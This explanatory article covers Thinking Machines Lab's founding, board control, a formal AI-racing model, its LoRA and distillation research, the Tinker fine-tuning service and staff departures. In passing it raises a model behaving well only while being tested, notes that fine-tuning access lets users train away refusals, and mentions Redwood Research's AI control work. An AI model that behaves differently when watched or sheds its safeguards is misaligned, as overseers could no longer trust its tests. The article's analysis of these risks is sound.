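# Thinking Machines Lab: open research, commercial products and the dispute over AI racing

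## The founding, the promises and the argument about racing, February to July 2025

Thinking Machines Lab is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco. Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer of OpenAI, launched it on February 18, 2025, with John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, as chief scientist. The company sells Tinker, a service for adapting existing AI models, and released Inkling, its first model, in July 2026. At the launch, the founders promised to publish their research, build systems that people can adapt to their own needs, and contribute to AI safety. They also promised to build models at the leading edge of capability, which put them in competition with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A newcomer with those aims could set a more careful example for the field or give existing developers another reason to hurry.

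A frontier laboratory is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. Its engineers gather very large amounts of text, images and other data and run a training program on thousands of specialized chips. The program adjusts billions of numbers in the model, called weights, until the model predicts the data well. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it. The laboratory then trains the model further to follow instructions, tests it, and usually sells access to it while keeping the weights on its own computers. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data or tasks. For example, a law firm might fine-tune a general model on its own contracts. Some developers release open weights, which anyone can download. Outsiders can then run and fine-tune the model without asking the developer, who cannot recall the copies. Open science means publishing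 methods, results and code so that others can check and reuse them. A company can practice open science without releasing its weights, or the reverse.

### The founders and what they promised

Murati came to the new company from OpenAI. Adamczyk and Ajemian (2024), in *Mira Murati’s departure leaves OpenAI with one fewer female exec*, reported that she resigned in September 2024 after six and a half years there. OpenAI's board had made her interim chief executive for a few days in November 2023 after firing Sam Altman, who later returned.

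Schulman, the new company's chief scientist, had worked at two of the laboratories it would compete with. He co-founded OpenAI in December 2015, shortly before finishing his doctorate at Berkeley, and led the team whose work on reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good outputs) produced ChatGPT. In August 2024 he moved to Anthropic, a rival laboratory. He said he wanted to focus more on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, and to return to hands-on technical work. He left Anthropic about six months later.

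About 30 people worked at the company when it launched, according to Axios' *Mira Murati debuts Thinking Machines Lab, her AI startup*. The chief technology officer was Barret Zoph, who had led OpenAI's research on post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. Data Phoenix also listed Lilian Weng (AI safety), Andrew Tulloch (pretraining, the first and largest stage of training) and Luke Metz (post-training) as co-founders. Together, the founders had worked on most of the steps in building a frontier model, but Tulloch, Zoph and Metz had all left by the end of January 2026.

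In its founding statement, Thinking Machines Lab described three gaps it meant to close. Scientists' understanding of frontier systems was falling behind the systems' abilities, a few top laboratories held most of the knowledge of how to train them, and people still found the systems hard to adapt to their own needs and values. The promises that followed are general, but an outsider could look for evidence of most of them.

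| Promise | What would bear it out |
|---|---|
| Publish technical blog posts, papers and code frequently | A steady run of work that outsiders can reproduce |
| Build systems that work with people, and not only autonomous ones | Products in which a person steers the work while it is going on |
| Build flexible systems that people can adapt | Tools that let customers change how a model behaves |
| Build models "at the frontier of capabilities" in domains such as science and programming | Test results level with the best models of the day |
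| Design research and products together | Research that feeds into products, and use of the products that feeds back into research |
| Safety: prevent misuse of released models while giving users as much freedom as possible | Tests, safeguards and monitoring for each release |
| Safety: share best practices and recipes for safe systems with the industry | Documents that other developers can apply |
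| Safety: speed up outside alignment research by sharing code, datasets and model specs | The code, the datasets and the specs themselves |

A model spec is a document that describes how a developer wants its model to behave. Outside researchers can use it to test whether the model behaves that way.

The statement sets no date, quantity or level of danger at which the company would hold a model back. It also does not promise open weights. Axios noted on launch day that the company's wish to be open did not necessarily mean its models would be open source. The first safety pledge aims both to prevent misuse and to preserve users' freedom. These aims conflict because each new restriction on misuse takes some freedom from users, and the company gave no rule for balancing them.

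Thinking Machines Lab based its safety pledges on an approach it called "empirical and iterative", in which a developer does research in advance, tests carefully in the real world, and learns from what goes wrong. Its examples were red-teaming, which means testing a model by trying to make it do harmful things, and monitoring after release. The founders expected the lessons from present systems to apply to more capable ones. If they are right, selling products contributes to safety, because use exposes failures. But monitoring catches a failure after it has happened. That is tolerable while failures are small and visible, but less so if a later model can do serious harm the first time it fails or can behave well whenever someone is testing it.

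Axios described Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, the startup of another former OpenAI executive, Ilya Sutskever, as more single-mindedly devoted than Thinking Machines Lab to AI more powerful than humans. The contrast is fair on emphasis but weaker on ambition, since the company's founding statement also made "model intelligence" the cornerstone of its plans and said that the most advanced models would bring the largest benefits. In July 2025 Murati combined collaboration with this ambition in a post reproduced by Dataconomy, which gave the company's purpose as "advancing collaborative general intelligence."

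### Money and control

That post accompanied the news that the company had closed its seed round, the first large sale of a startup's shares to outside investors. It raised $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion before it had released a product. Reports in June had put the expected valuation at $10 billion. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led the round, joined by Accel, ServiceNow, Cisco, Jane Street and the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD. The government of Albania, Murati's country of origin, invested $10 million and had to amend its 2025 budget to do so.

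Fortune (2025) called the lab's seed round the largest in the history of venture capital. It is unclear whether the record still stands. On December 2, 2026, Dean (2026) announced in *Our Seed Round* a $1.2 billion round for his AI startup, Discovery Loop. That is well short of the lab's round, but very large early rounds had become common by then. According to the data firm Crunchbase, cited in Fortune (2026), rounds of $100 million or more took over 40 percent of the money invested in seed and Series A rounds, the two earliest stages of venture funding, in the first weeks of 2026.

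Thinking Machines Lab is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' financial interests. The directors can give up some profit for safety, but they decide how much, so it matters a good deal who controls the board.

Press reports described the terms of the deal in the spring of 2025, before the round closed. *Thinking Machines Lab CEO Has Unusual Control in Andreessen-Led Deal* (Palazzolo and Mascarenhas) reported that Murati would have a board vote equal to those of all the other directors combined, plus one. On a board with four other directors, she would cast five votes out of nine. *The new extreme in ‘founder friendly’ deals* (Garfinkle, 2025), citing the same outlet's reporting, added that the founding team would hold shares with 100 times the voting weight of ordinary ones. Founders who owned 1 percent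 of the shares would then have a bare majority of the shareholders' votes. According to *VCs Are Giving AI Founders Ever More Leverage* (Palazzolo), the terms in practice gave Murati a veto over such matters as accepting an offer for the company or firing executives. The company declined to comment to Garfinkle.

The investors Garfinkle interviewed disagreed about the arrangement. Greg Sands of Costanoa Ventures called it an innovation that solves a real problem, because investors gain board seats with each funding round and can end up in control. Nnamdi Okike of 645 Ventures objected that a founder who wins every vote "invalidates the core function of the board," which is to govern major decisions. Garfinkle added that such terms seldom last by themselves, because later investors can insist on ordinary ones if the company does poorly.

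None of them was talking about safety, but both arguments apply to it. A founder with a deciding vote can refuse investors who want a model released early, but she can also overrule a director who wants to wait. The structure therefore protects the company's safety promises only as far as Murati chooses to keep them.

Murati has publicly argued against arrangements of this kind. In *Thinking Machines' Murati on AI's Next Chapter* (2026), an interview with Bloomberg's Emily Chang on June 4, she said that governance and decision making "should not hinge on one person" and that there should be checks and balances. She thinks people talk too much about the character of AI leaders and too little about institutions, since well-intentioned people also misjudge the consequences of a decision. In *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product*, Dina (2026) reasonably paraphrases her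 as saying that AI has "too few structural checks".

If the reported terms survived to the closing, major decisions at her own company depend on one person by design. Her experience at OpenAI may partly explain this. She told Chang that OpenAI would quite likely have imploded in November 2023 had she not acted after the board fired Altman, and under the reported terms no board could remove her in the same way. The remedy she proposed in the interview focused less on boards than on giving outsiders the knowledge and tools to judge AI systems for themselves, which she gave as part of the reason for her laboratory's open approach. Openness does provide a check, but a weak one, because a researcher who reads the company's papers can criticize a decision to release a model but cannot stop it.

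### A model of the race

In AI policy, racing means competition in which developers cut safety work or move faster than they think wise because they fear a rival will get there first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presented a simple mathematical model of this more than eleven years before Murati's company existed.

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 whoever causes it, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity.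 When *e* = 0, a team does not mind who succeeds, and when *e* = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The larger µ is, the more capability matters relative to skimping on safety.

The authors looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Take first the case in which nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. All teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *se* to it, so the gain is ε*se*/µ. The cost is the extra risk of disaster in the races it would have won anyway, which is ε/*n*. The teams stop cutting when gain and cost are equal:

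*s* = µ/(*en*), and the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(*en*),

as long as µ is smaller than *en*. If µ is larger, every team chooses complete safety.

When µ = 1 and *e* = 1, *s* is 1/2 with two teams, and the race ends in disaster half the time. With three teams, *s* falls to 1/3 and the risk rises to about 67 percent. A third team reduces each team's chance of winning, so each has less to lose from making its own project more dangerous, while the gain from reducing safety stays the same. The teams themselves are also worse off. With two teams, each has an expected payoff of 0.25 at the equilibrium, compared with 0.5 if both kept to full safety.

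In this example, more knowledge makes disaster more likely. If each of the two teams learns its own capability *x* but not its rival's, the equilibrium safety level is *x*/2. Only a team with the highest possible capability is then as careful as both teams were in ignorance, and every weaker team takes more risk. The risk of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent. When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is Δ/*e*, capped at 1, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. The runner-up can overtake only by undercutting the leader's safety by more than Δ, and when the leader's safety is Δ/*e*, the added danger cancels the benefit of winning. A leader with a narrow lead therefore has to run large risks to keep it. The overall risk is again 67 percent. Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance is never more dangerous than the other two cases, whatever the enmity, though which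 of those two is worse varies.

Adding teams can raise or lower the risk. It raises the risk when teams know no one's capabilities or everyone's, except where µ is so large that teams without this information stay completely safe anyway. It lowers the risk when teams know only their own capabilities and µ is high, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom wins against many rivals. With µ = 10 and *e* = 1, adding a third team lowers the risk from about 1.3 percent to 0.7 percent.

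The percentages are not estimates for any real race. The model has a single finish line and one winner, with no customers, regulators or lawsuits, and every team has the same level of enmity toward the others, a simplification acknowledged in the paper. Each team's safety work also applies only to its own system, so the model cannot represent a laboratory that publishes a method its rivals can use. The model does show the direction of each factor's effect, which is enough to identify where the disagreement about new laboratories lies.

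### Whether a new laboratory helps

Armstrong and colleagues argue most clearly that new laboratories generally make racing worse, with the exception just described. Of the ways to change the number of teams, they found encouraging mergers the most useful. They thought splitting a team would help only in very specific situations, and only if the separated teams could somehow forget each other's capabilities. They had no particular company in mind, but the remark closely fits Thinking Machines Lab, because many of its founders came from OpenAI and knew a great deal about what it could do.

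Coordination also gets harder as the field grows, both because more teams have to agree and because, in the model, each team gains more by cheating. Suppose all the teams have agreed on complete safety, again with no knowledge of capabilities. For each small unit of safety a team secretly gives up, it gains *e*/µ and loses 1/*n*. With µ and *e* both at 1, the net gain per unit is 1/2 when there are two teams and 2/3 when there are three.

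The model does not include money, so the worry about capital needs a different argument. Don Butler of Thomvest Ventures told Garfinkle that an investor in Murati's round could expect to get the money back at worst, because a larger firm would pay one or two billion dollars for the team, and might otherwise own part of the next Meta or Google. Garfinkle concluded that terms like these hold a founder to a standard "where anything less than trillion-dollar success falls short." Neither of them mentioned safety. But racing starts from pressure to keep up, and a company that has taken $2 billion on those expectations will find it expensive to fall behind on purpose.

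Murati has argued the opposite for her own company. She told Chang that "plurality is good" and that the world gains from having several perspectives on how to build the technology. She granted that a very high barrier to entry keeps the number of players small, but saw plenty of room for a laboratory that builds something different. In *Thinking Machines’ Murati on AI’s Next Chapter*, she also described current AI development as very concentrated. The founding statement adds that outside researchers would get code and datasets they now lack, and that other developers would get safety practices to copy, which could raise the norms of the whole industry.

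Part of this fits the race model. Armstrong and colleagues listed sharing technologies or discoveries among the ways to reduce enmity, and in the no-information case the risk depends on enmity multiplied by the number of teams. A third team would leave the risk at 50 percent if its arrival reduced enmity from 1 to 2/3, which is a lot to expect of one small company. Rivals learn little about how close a laboratory is to a breakthrough from its recipe for testing a model's safeguards, but they may learn a good deal from a paper on a new training method or a table of test scores, and in the model such knowledge makes the race more dangerous. A new laboratory spreads power among more companies but does not reduce its concentration inside each one, and on the reported terms power inside Murati's company is extremely concentrated.

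There is also an argument that a new laboratory matters little, for good or ill, while it remains behind the frontier. It follows from the version of the model in which all capabilities are public. If the leader has a capability of 0.9, the runner-up has 0.6 and *e* = 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3. A newcomer at 0.5 would not change this, because the leader responds only to the team closest behind, but a newcomer at 0.8 would lower the leader's safety level to 0.1. In July 2025 Thinking Machines Lab had not released any AI model. A year later, Chang listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta and suggested to Murati that her rivals still had a significant head start.

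This reasoning works only if rivals know the newcomer is behind. When nobody knows who is ahead, every additional team has its full effect on the race, and rivals cannot easily tell how advanced a secretive company with $2 billion and a staff of well-known researchers is. The reasoning also requires the newcomer to stay behind, and the founders had said from the start that they did not intend to.

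## Published research and the Tinker service, from September 2025

Thinking Machines Lab published the first post on its research blog, Connectionism, on September 10, 2025, nearly seven months after it promised to publish frequently. It published three more by October 27, then none for over six months. Browserless' *Explore Thinking Machines Blog (Connectionism)* (2026), a mid-July guide to the blog, lists only one later post, from May, on models built for live collaboration. Thinking Machines' *The Future Worth Building Is Human* (2026), an essay on the company's mission, appeared on the same site on July 10 and brings the total to six.

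The company published four posts in seven weeks, but only two in the next eight and a half months. Three of the six are about training methods: *LoRA Without Regret*, *On-Policy Distillation* and *Modular Manifolds*, which is about keeping a model's weights within set limits during training. One is about the computing infrastructure that runs models. None is mainly about safety, although the July essay has a part on "decentralized alignment". The company did better at sharing code, since it maintains the Tinker cookbook, a public collection of worked training programs. The July essay gives the company's reason for publishing: "the power to shape AI requires deep understanding of how it's made."

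### Why identical questions get different answers

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by Horace He and colleagues, explained why a language model often gives different answers to the same question, even at the temperature-zero setting. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable one, so the answer should always be the same.

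Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. The team repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip, and the results matched to the last bit. They showed that the unpredictable order in which a chip's parallel cores finish their work is not the main cause of varying results, though many engineers had blamed it.

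The cause is batching, in which a server processes requests from many users together. The size of each batch depends on how busy the server is. Kernels, the low-level programs that do the arithmetic, divide up their sums differently for small and large batches to keep every core working. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service, though not on what they ask.

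The team wrote batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. This was hardest for attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones. Standard software might divide a text of 1,000 tokens into four parts of 250, and change that number of parts with the load. The new version fixes the part size at 256 tokens, giving three full parts and one of 232, so the boundaries don't move when the load changes.

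To test the fix, the team asked Qwen3-235B, an open-weights model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. With ordinary kernels, the model gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With the new kernels, all 1,000 responses were the same. The new kernels were slower, taking 42 seconds in a separate test on a smaller model to do a job that normally took 26.

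Reproducibility also matters for reinforcement learning. The software that generates the model's outputs and the software that updates its weights usually compute slightly different probabilities, so the model in effect learns from text that a slightly different model wrote. When the team ignored this mismatch in an experiment, training collapsed partway through. Training ran smoothly both when they removed the mismatch and when they applied a standard statistical correction, so the experiment does not show that exact reproducibility is necessary.

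The most direct use for safety work is in testing, because an auditor who sees a model misbehave will want to reproduce the behavior. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changes in batch size, or in the number and type of chips, can alter a model's answers and its measured accuracy, especially in models that reason at length before answering. Batch-invariant kernels make it possible to reproduce results on a fixed setup, but an auditor with different chips or software may still get different ones.

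### LoRA

Fine-tuning a large model in full changes all its weights and usually takes about ten times as many chips as running it. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a method that other researchers introduced in 2021, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition called an adapter. For each weight matrix *W*, the adapted model uses

*W*′ = *W* + γ*BA*,

where *B* and *A* are two thin matrices and γ is a fixed scaling factor. Suppose *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, *B* has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and *A* has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they hold 131,072 numbers, 1/128 of the original or about 0.8 percent. The product *BA* is as large as *W* and can change every number in it, but only through combinations of 16 independent patterns. A higher rank allows more complicated changes.

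Researchers disagreed about how much this saving reduces quality. In Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, John Schulman and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, using ranks from 1 to 512 on Qwen models and Meta's Llama models. They searched for the best learning rate (the size of each training step) separately in every condition. The best rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, so using one rate for both would have been unfair to at least one of them.

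With the right settings, LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets. One of those settings is which matrices get adapters. The 2021 paper recommended adapting only the attention matrices, but Schulman's team got much better results when they included the other large matrices, which hold most of a model's weights. Adapters with 0.24 billion parameters on those other matrices outperformed attention-only adapters with 0.25 billion.

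LoRA performs worse than full fine-tuning when the data contain more information than the adapter can store. Training continues past that point but becomes less efficient. Averaging each update over a large batch of examples also sometimes hurts LoRA more than full fine-tuning, and raising the rank does not help.

In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, even rank 1 was enough. Schulman's team explained this by estimating how much information the model had to learn. The reward at the end of an attempt provides roughly one bit, right or wrong. One experiment used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, so the model had at most about 320,000 bits to learn. A rank-1 adapter for that model has 3 million numbers, which is ample room. The team cautioned that the one-bit estimate may apply only to policy gradient methods, the type of reinforcement learning they used.

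LoRA reduces the arithmetic much less than it reduces the number of parameters trained, because the computer still has to pass every token through the original weights and pass the error signal back through them. For an *N* by *N* matrix, full fine-tuning takes 3*N*² multiplications per token, and LoRA at rank *R* takes 2*N*² + 6*NR*. In the example above, that is 50.3 million against 33.9 million, or about 67 percent as much. LoRA mainly saves memory, so training needs only slightly more hardware than running the model.

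Baseten (2025), a company that sells computing services for AI models, soon tested the result by fine-tuning a model to write clinical notes. It found that ranks of 8 and above kept up with full fine-tuning at 30,000 examples, while ranks 1 and 4 began to fall behind. Baseten has a commercial interest in cheap fine-tuning, but its results show the same capacity limit that Schulman's team found. Later experiments at Thinking Machines Lab also show this limit, with a rank-32 adapter trailing full fine-tuning by 13 percent after training on a very large set of mathematics examples.

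### On-policy distillation

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Usually, the teacher writes the answers and the student learns to reproduce them. The student sees only the situations a strong model gets into, so it gets no practice in recovering from its own mistakes. In reinforcement learning, the student writes its own answers, but a single grade at the end does not show where an answer went wrong. On-policy distillation combines the advantages of both methods by having the student write an answer and the teacher score every token in it.

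The score is the logarithm of the probability the teacher gave that token, minus the logarithm of the probability the student gave it. If the student gave a token a probability of 50 percent and the teacher gave it 5 percent, the score is ln(0.05/0.5), or about −2.3. If the probabilities are equal, the score is zero. Training makes tokens with negative scores less likely. Kevin Lu and colleagues illustrated this in Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* with a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student did the arithmetic but overlooked that the ice would melt. The teacher's scores penalized the phrases where the reasoning went wrong but not the wrong final answer, because it was predictable from those phrases.

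Lu's team started with a small Qwen model that had been trained on 400,000 examples and scored 60 percent on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. On-policy distillation raised its score to 70 percent in about 150 training steps. The team estimated that ordinary distillation would need about 2 million examples to reach the same score and would use 9 to 30 times as much computation. The lower figure assumes that the teacher model's examples already exist, while the higher one includes the computation needed to generate them. Both figures depend on extending a trend line well beyond the data.

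The comparison with reinforcement learning comes partly from Alibaba's Qwen team, which reported that reinforcement learning took 17,920 hours of chip time to reach 67.6 percent on the same test, while on-policy distillation took 1,800 hours to reach 74.4 percent. Lu's team also compared the methods directly by training a model with reinforcement learning and then using it to teach a fresh copy of the original. The copy matched the teacher using 50 to 100 times less computation, though that figure excludes the computation used to train the teacher. The method is therefore an efficient way to copy an ability that a model already has, but it is much less clear that it is a good way to create a new one.

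Another experiment, more relevant to safety, dealt with the damage that further training often does to what a model learned earlier. Lu's team trained a Qwen model on the company's internal documents, and its ability to follow instructions declined. They then used the original model as a teacher to restore that ability.

| Model | Questions about company documents | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
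| Original | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The 70/30 model after on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

The team measured instruction following and did not test whether the model refused dangerous requests. If the procedure also works for refusals, a company could train a model for its own business and then restore safeguards that the training had weakened.

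Lu and colleagues credited the method to earlier work by Agarwal and colleagues, Gu and colleagues, and the Qwen team. They added a replication, a clear explanation and working code. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, a 2026 analysis of when the method works, treats the replication as independent confirmation that it is efficient. Ko, Abdali and colleagues have since reported in *Relaxed On-Policy Distillation* that a few tokens with very negative scores can dominate the training and suppress plausible lines of reasoning too early.

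### How Tinker works

On October 1, 2025, two days after the LoRA post, the company launched Tinker, its fine-tuning service for open-weights models. Kellogg (2025), in *ThinkyMachines*, noted that the post had "telegraphed" the product and given LoRA legitimacy. The research complemented the product, as the founders had promised. The company therefore also had a commercial reason to publish this particular result, although others have reproduced its experimental findings.

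Tinker's customers write their own training program and run it on their own machines. They choose the data, the rewards and the loss, which is the measure of error that training tries to reduce. Thinking Machines Lab supplies the chips, keeps the model's weights on them, and deals with scheduling and hardware failures. Four commands connect the two sides, as Thinking Machines' *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes:

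- `sample` generates text from the model in its current state.
- `forward_backward` runs examples through the model and works out how each adapter weight should change to reduce the loss.
- `optim_step` makes those changes.
- `save_state` stores the result so that training can resume later.

To train a model to imitate examples, a customer repeatedly calls `forward_backward` and `optim_step`. For reinforcement learning, the customer's program first calls `sample`, grades the outputs by any standard the customer chooses, and sends the grades back with the next `forward_backward` call. This gives customers far more control than a service that takes a file of examples and returns a finished model.

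LoRA makes the service affordable. The original weights never change, so one copy can serve many customers, each with a separate adapter, while full fine-tuning would require a whole copy for each customer. For the matrix in the example above, rank-16 adapters for 100 customers would add 13.1 million numbers, fewer than a second copy of the matrix would.

At first the company kept a waiting list and vetted the people it admitted. This was sensible, because someone who controls the data and the loss can train a model to stop refusing harmful requests about as easily as they can train it to read contracts. On December 12, 2025, the company opened Tinker to everyone. Thinking Machines' *Tinker: General Availability and Vision Input* announced a new model, a new interface and support for images, but no safeguard to replace vetting. People could already do the same training with downloaded weights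 and rented chips, but Tinker removed much of the engineering this required, though the company can close a customer's account.

Tinker began with 14 text-only models from the Qwen and Llama families. By October 2026 the company had added more than 20, including models from Nvidia, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, and its own Inkling. They range from 4 billion to a trillion parameters, and most accept images. The company also retires models. In June 2026 it noted that both models used in its distillation experiment were no longer available on Tinker, and it rewrote the published recipe to use newer ones. Anyone who wants to repeat the original experiment exactly has to find the old weights and run them elsewhere.

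### Who uses it

Tinker's first users were AI researchers who knew how to train models but did not want to manage the machines. Groups at Princeton and Stanford used it for mathematical theorem provers and chemistry models. Businesses later used it for projects in finance, hardware design and programming. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes how the forecasting company Mantic, an early customer, trained models to predict political and other events. Thinking Machines reports that some customers' models beat frontier models at their particular tasks. It also promises that customers own their data and that it will never train on that data. This is good for privacy, but outsiders see only the results that customers choose to disclose.

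Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI control, meaning ways to keep an AI system from doing harm even if it is trying to, was an early user. It used Tinker to train a Qwen model by reinforcement learning on difficult control tasks. Such work requires access to a model's training, which the leading laboratories seldom give outsiders, and computing hardware that a nonprofit can rarely afford. Thinking Machines has also offered safety researchers grants of up to $50,000 in Tinker credits, which can pay for many LoRA experiments but not for salaries or other companies' services.

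Thinking Machines' *Tinker: Call for Community Projects* (2025) asked for, among other things, "a clean self-hosted implementation of the Tinker training API", which would let researchers run the same programs on their own machines without paying for the service. This suggests that the company wasn't only trying to lock in its customers.

### Whether published methods help rivals

Rivals can use everything described so far, and other developers adopted it quickly. Twelve days after the post on identical answers, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced that SGLang, a widely used free program for running language models, had built on the lab's kernels. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* explains how to reproduce the LoRA results with its own training software, and Tang's *On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning with SkyRL* does much the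 same for distillation. All of these tools are available both to safety researchers and to companies trying to catch up with OpenAI.

The company describes Tinker as bringing everyone "the same post-training API frontier labs use internally". If that is right, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google learned little from it, and the main beneficiaries are universities, small companies and developers some way behind the frontier. That supports the founders' case for spreading knowledge, but in the race model a narrower lead also makes the leader less careful.

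These methods can narrow the gap only so far. They all improve an existing model, and none makes the first and most expensive stage of training much cheaper. On-policy distillation also requires the teacher's probability for each token the student writes. Anyone can compute these probabilities for an open-weights model, but the owner of a closed model can decline to provide them. The method therefore spreads the abilities of the best open models more readily than those of the best closed ones. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the final stage of training for the lab's own model, Inkling, used data from existing open models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5.

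The published methods probably speed up trailing labs a little and the leading ones hardly at all. They benefit safety indirectly, since reproducible outputs help people who test models and cheap fine-tuning helps groups like Redwood. But the three technical posts contain no tests for dangerous abilities, no red-teaming results and no method for detecting deception. Of what the founders had promised to share for safety, the lab published only code on its blog, and most of that code is for training models.

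## Departures, computing power and new money, October 2025 to late 2026

Four of the six co-founders of Thinking Machines Lab left between October 2025 and July 2026, one for Meta and three for OpenAI. Only Murati, the chief executive, and Schulman, the chief scientist, remained in December 2026. Over the same period the company committed to a computing project that would draw about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces, and sought billions of dollars more from investors.

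### Who left, and who replaced them

Meta began recruiting the company's staff after failing to buy the company. The Next Web's *Meta has hired five founding members of Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines Lab* (2026) puts the reported offer at $1 billion. After Murati refused, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, approached more than a dozen of her employees, according to press accounts that Reuters summarized. All of them turned him down at first, according to *Thinking Machines Lab* (Veeravalli, 2026), a profile from the research arm of the investment firm Contrary.

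Andrew Tulloch changed his mind and joined Meta in October 2025. A Thinking Machines spokesperson said he had left "for personal reasons". The Decoder's *Mark Zuckerberg still seeks AI talent as Meta hires Andrew Tulloch* put Meta's offer at up to $1.5 billion over six years, though Meta had called that figure "ridiculous". If the figure is right, the offer was worth up to three quarters of what Thinking Machines raised in its seed round.

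On January 14, 2026, Murati announced on X that the company had parted ways with Barret Zoph, its chief technology officer, and that Soumith Chintala would succeed him. Fifty-eight minutes later, Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, announced that OpenAI had hired Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz, a researcher on Thinking Machines' founding team. In the post, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati's AI Startup* (2026), she wrote that the hires had been "in the works for several weeks".

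Both statements can be true, because Murati ended Zoph's employment after he had been looking to leave for about three months. Simo told OpenAI's staff in a memo that Zoph had informed Murati on Monday that he was considering leaving, and that she fired him on Wednesday. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) cites the memo from Bloomberg's reporting. Zoph has also said that he contacted Sam Altman about returning as early as October 2025, soon after Tulloch left. The day after the firing, reports named two more researchers who were leaving, Lia Guy and Ian O'Connell.

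Meta also kept hiring from Thinking Machines. Joshua Gross, who built Tinker, moved there in March. In April, press counts of "founding members" at Meta rose from five to seven. The higher figure comes from a Business Insider report cited in *Meta’s loss is Thinking Machines’ gain*. These counts cover the founding team of 42, which includes the six co-founders. By May, 13 of the 42 had left the company.

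Lilian Weng left at the end of July, the fourth co-founder to do so. She wrote that she had been ill more often in the previous seven months than at any other time in her life, and that the workload had become more than her health could bear. She had considered a narrower role at the company but decided it would not suit her. The Next Web's *She left the AI race over her health* reported that within days she was back at OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. With her departure, at least 14 members of the founding team, or one in three, have left.

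| Date | Who left | Role | Destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Andrew Tulloch | Co-founder, pretraining | Meta |
| January 2026 | Barret Zoph | Co-founder, chief technology officer | OpenAI |
| January 2026 | Luke Metz | Co-founder, post-training | OpenAI |
| January 2026 | Sam Schoenholz | Founding team | OpenAI |
| January 2026 | Lia Guy | Researcher | OpenAI |
| January 2026 | Ian O'Connell | Researcher | Not reported at the time |
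| March 2026 | Joshua Gross | Built Tinker | Meta |
| July 2026 | Lilian Weng | Co-founder, AI safety | OpenAI |

The company's staff grew from about 30 to about 120 in the year to March 2026, and a person close to the company told Axios that it had hired more people from the top laboratories than it had lost to rivals. Meta appears to have been its largest single source of researchers, according to a review of LinkedIn profiles in *Meta's loss is Thinking Machines' gain*. While at Meta, Chintala had helped create PyTorch, the software that most AI researchers use to build models. Another hire from Meta, Kenneth Li, had spent only ten months there. The founders who left Thinking Machines had led much of the work on training, but the company still finished Inkling and released it in July.

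### Why they left

Money is the best-supported explanation for the January departures. A former OpenAI researcher in contact with the company's employees told Kahn and Goldman that the exits "have more to do with money than otherwise" and that OpenAI was offering "insane packages". A start-up can offer shares that may one day be worth billions, but established companies can pay large sums in cash. Google and Meta had also given researchers stock that they could sell within months, and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic could expect a public offering. Some researchers also expect AI to take over part of their work and want to be paid well before it does, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026).

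Pay alone cannot explain the departures, because everyone had refused Meta's offers in August 2025. Something else changed for at least some of those who later left.

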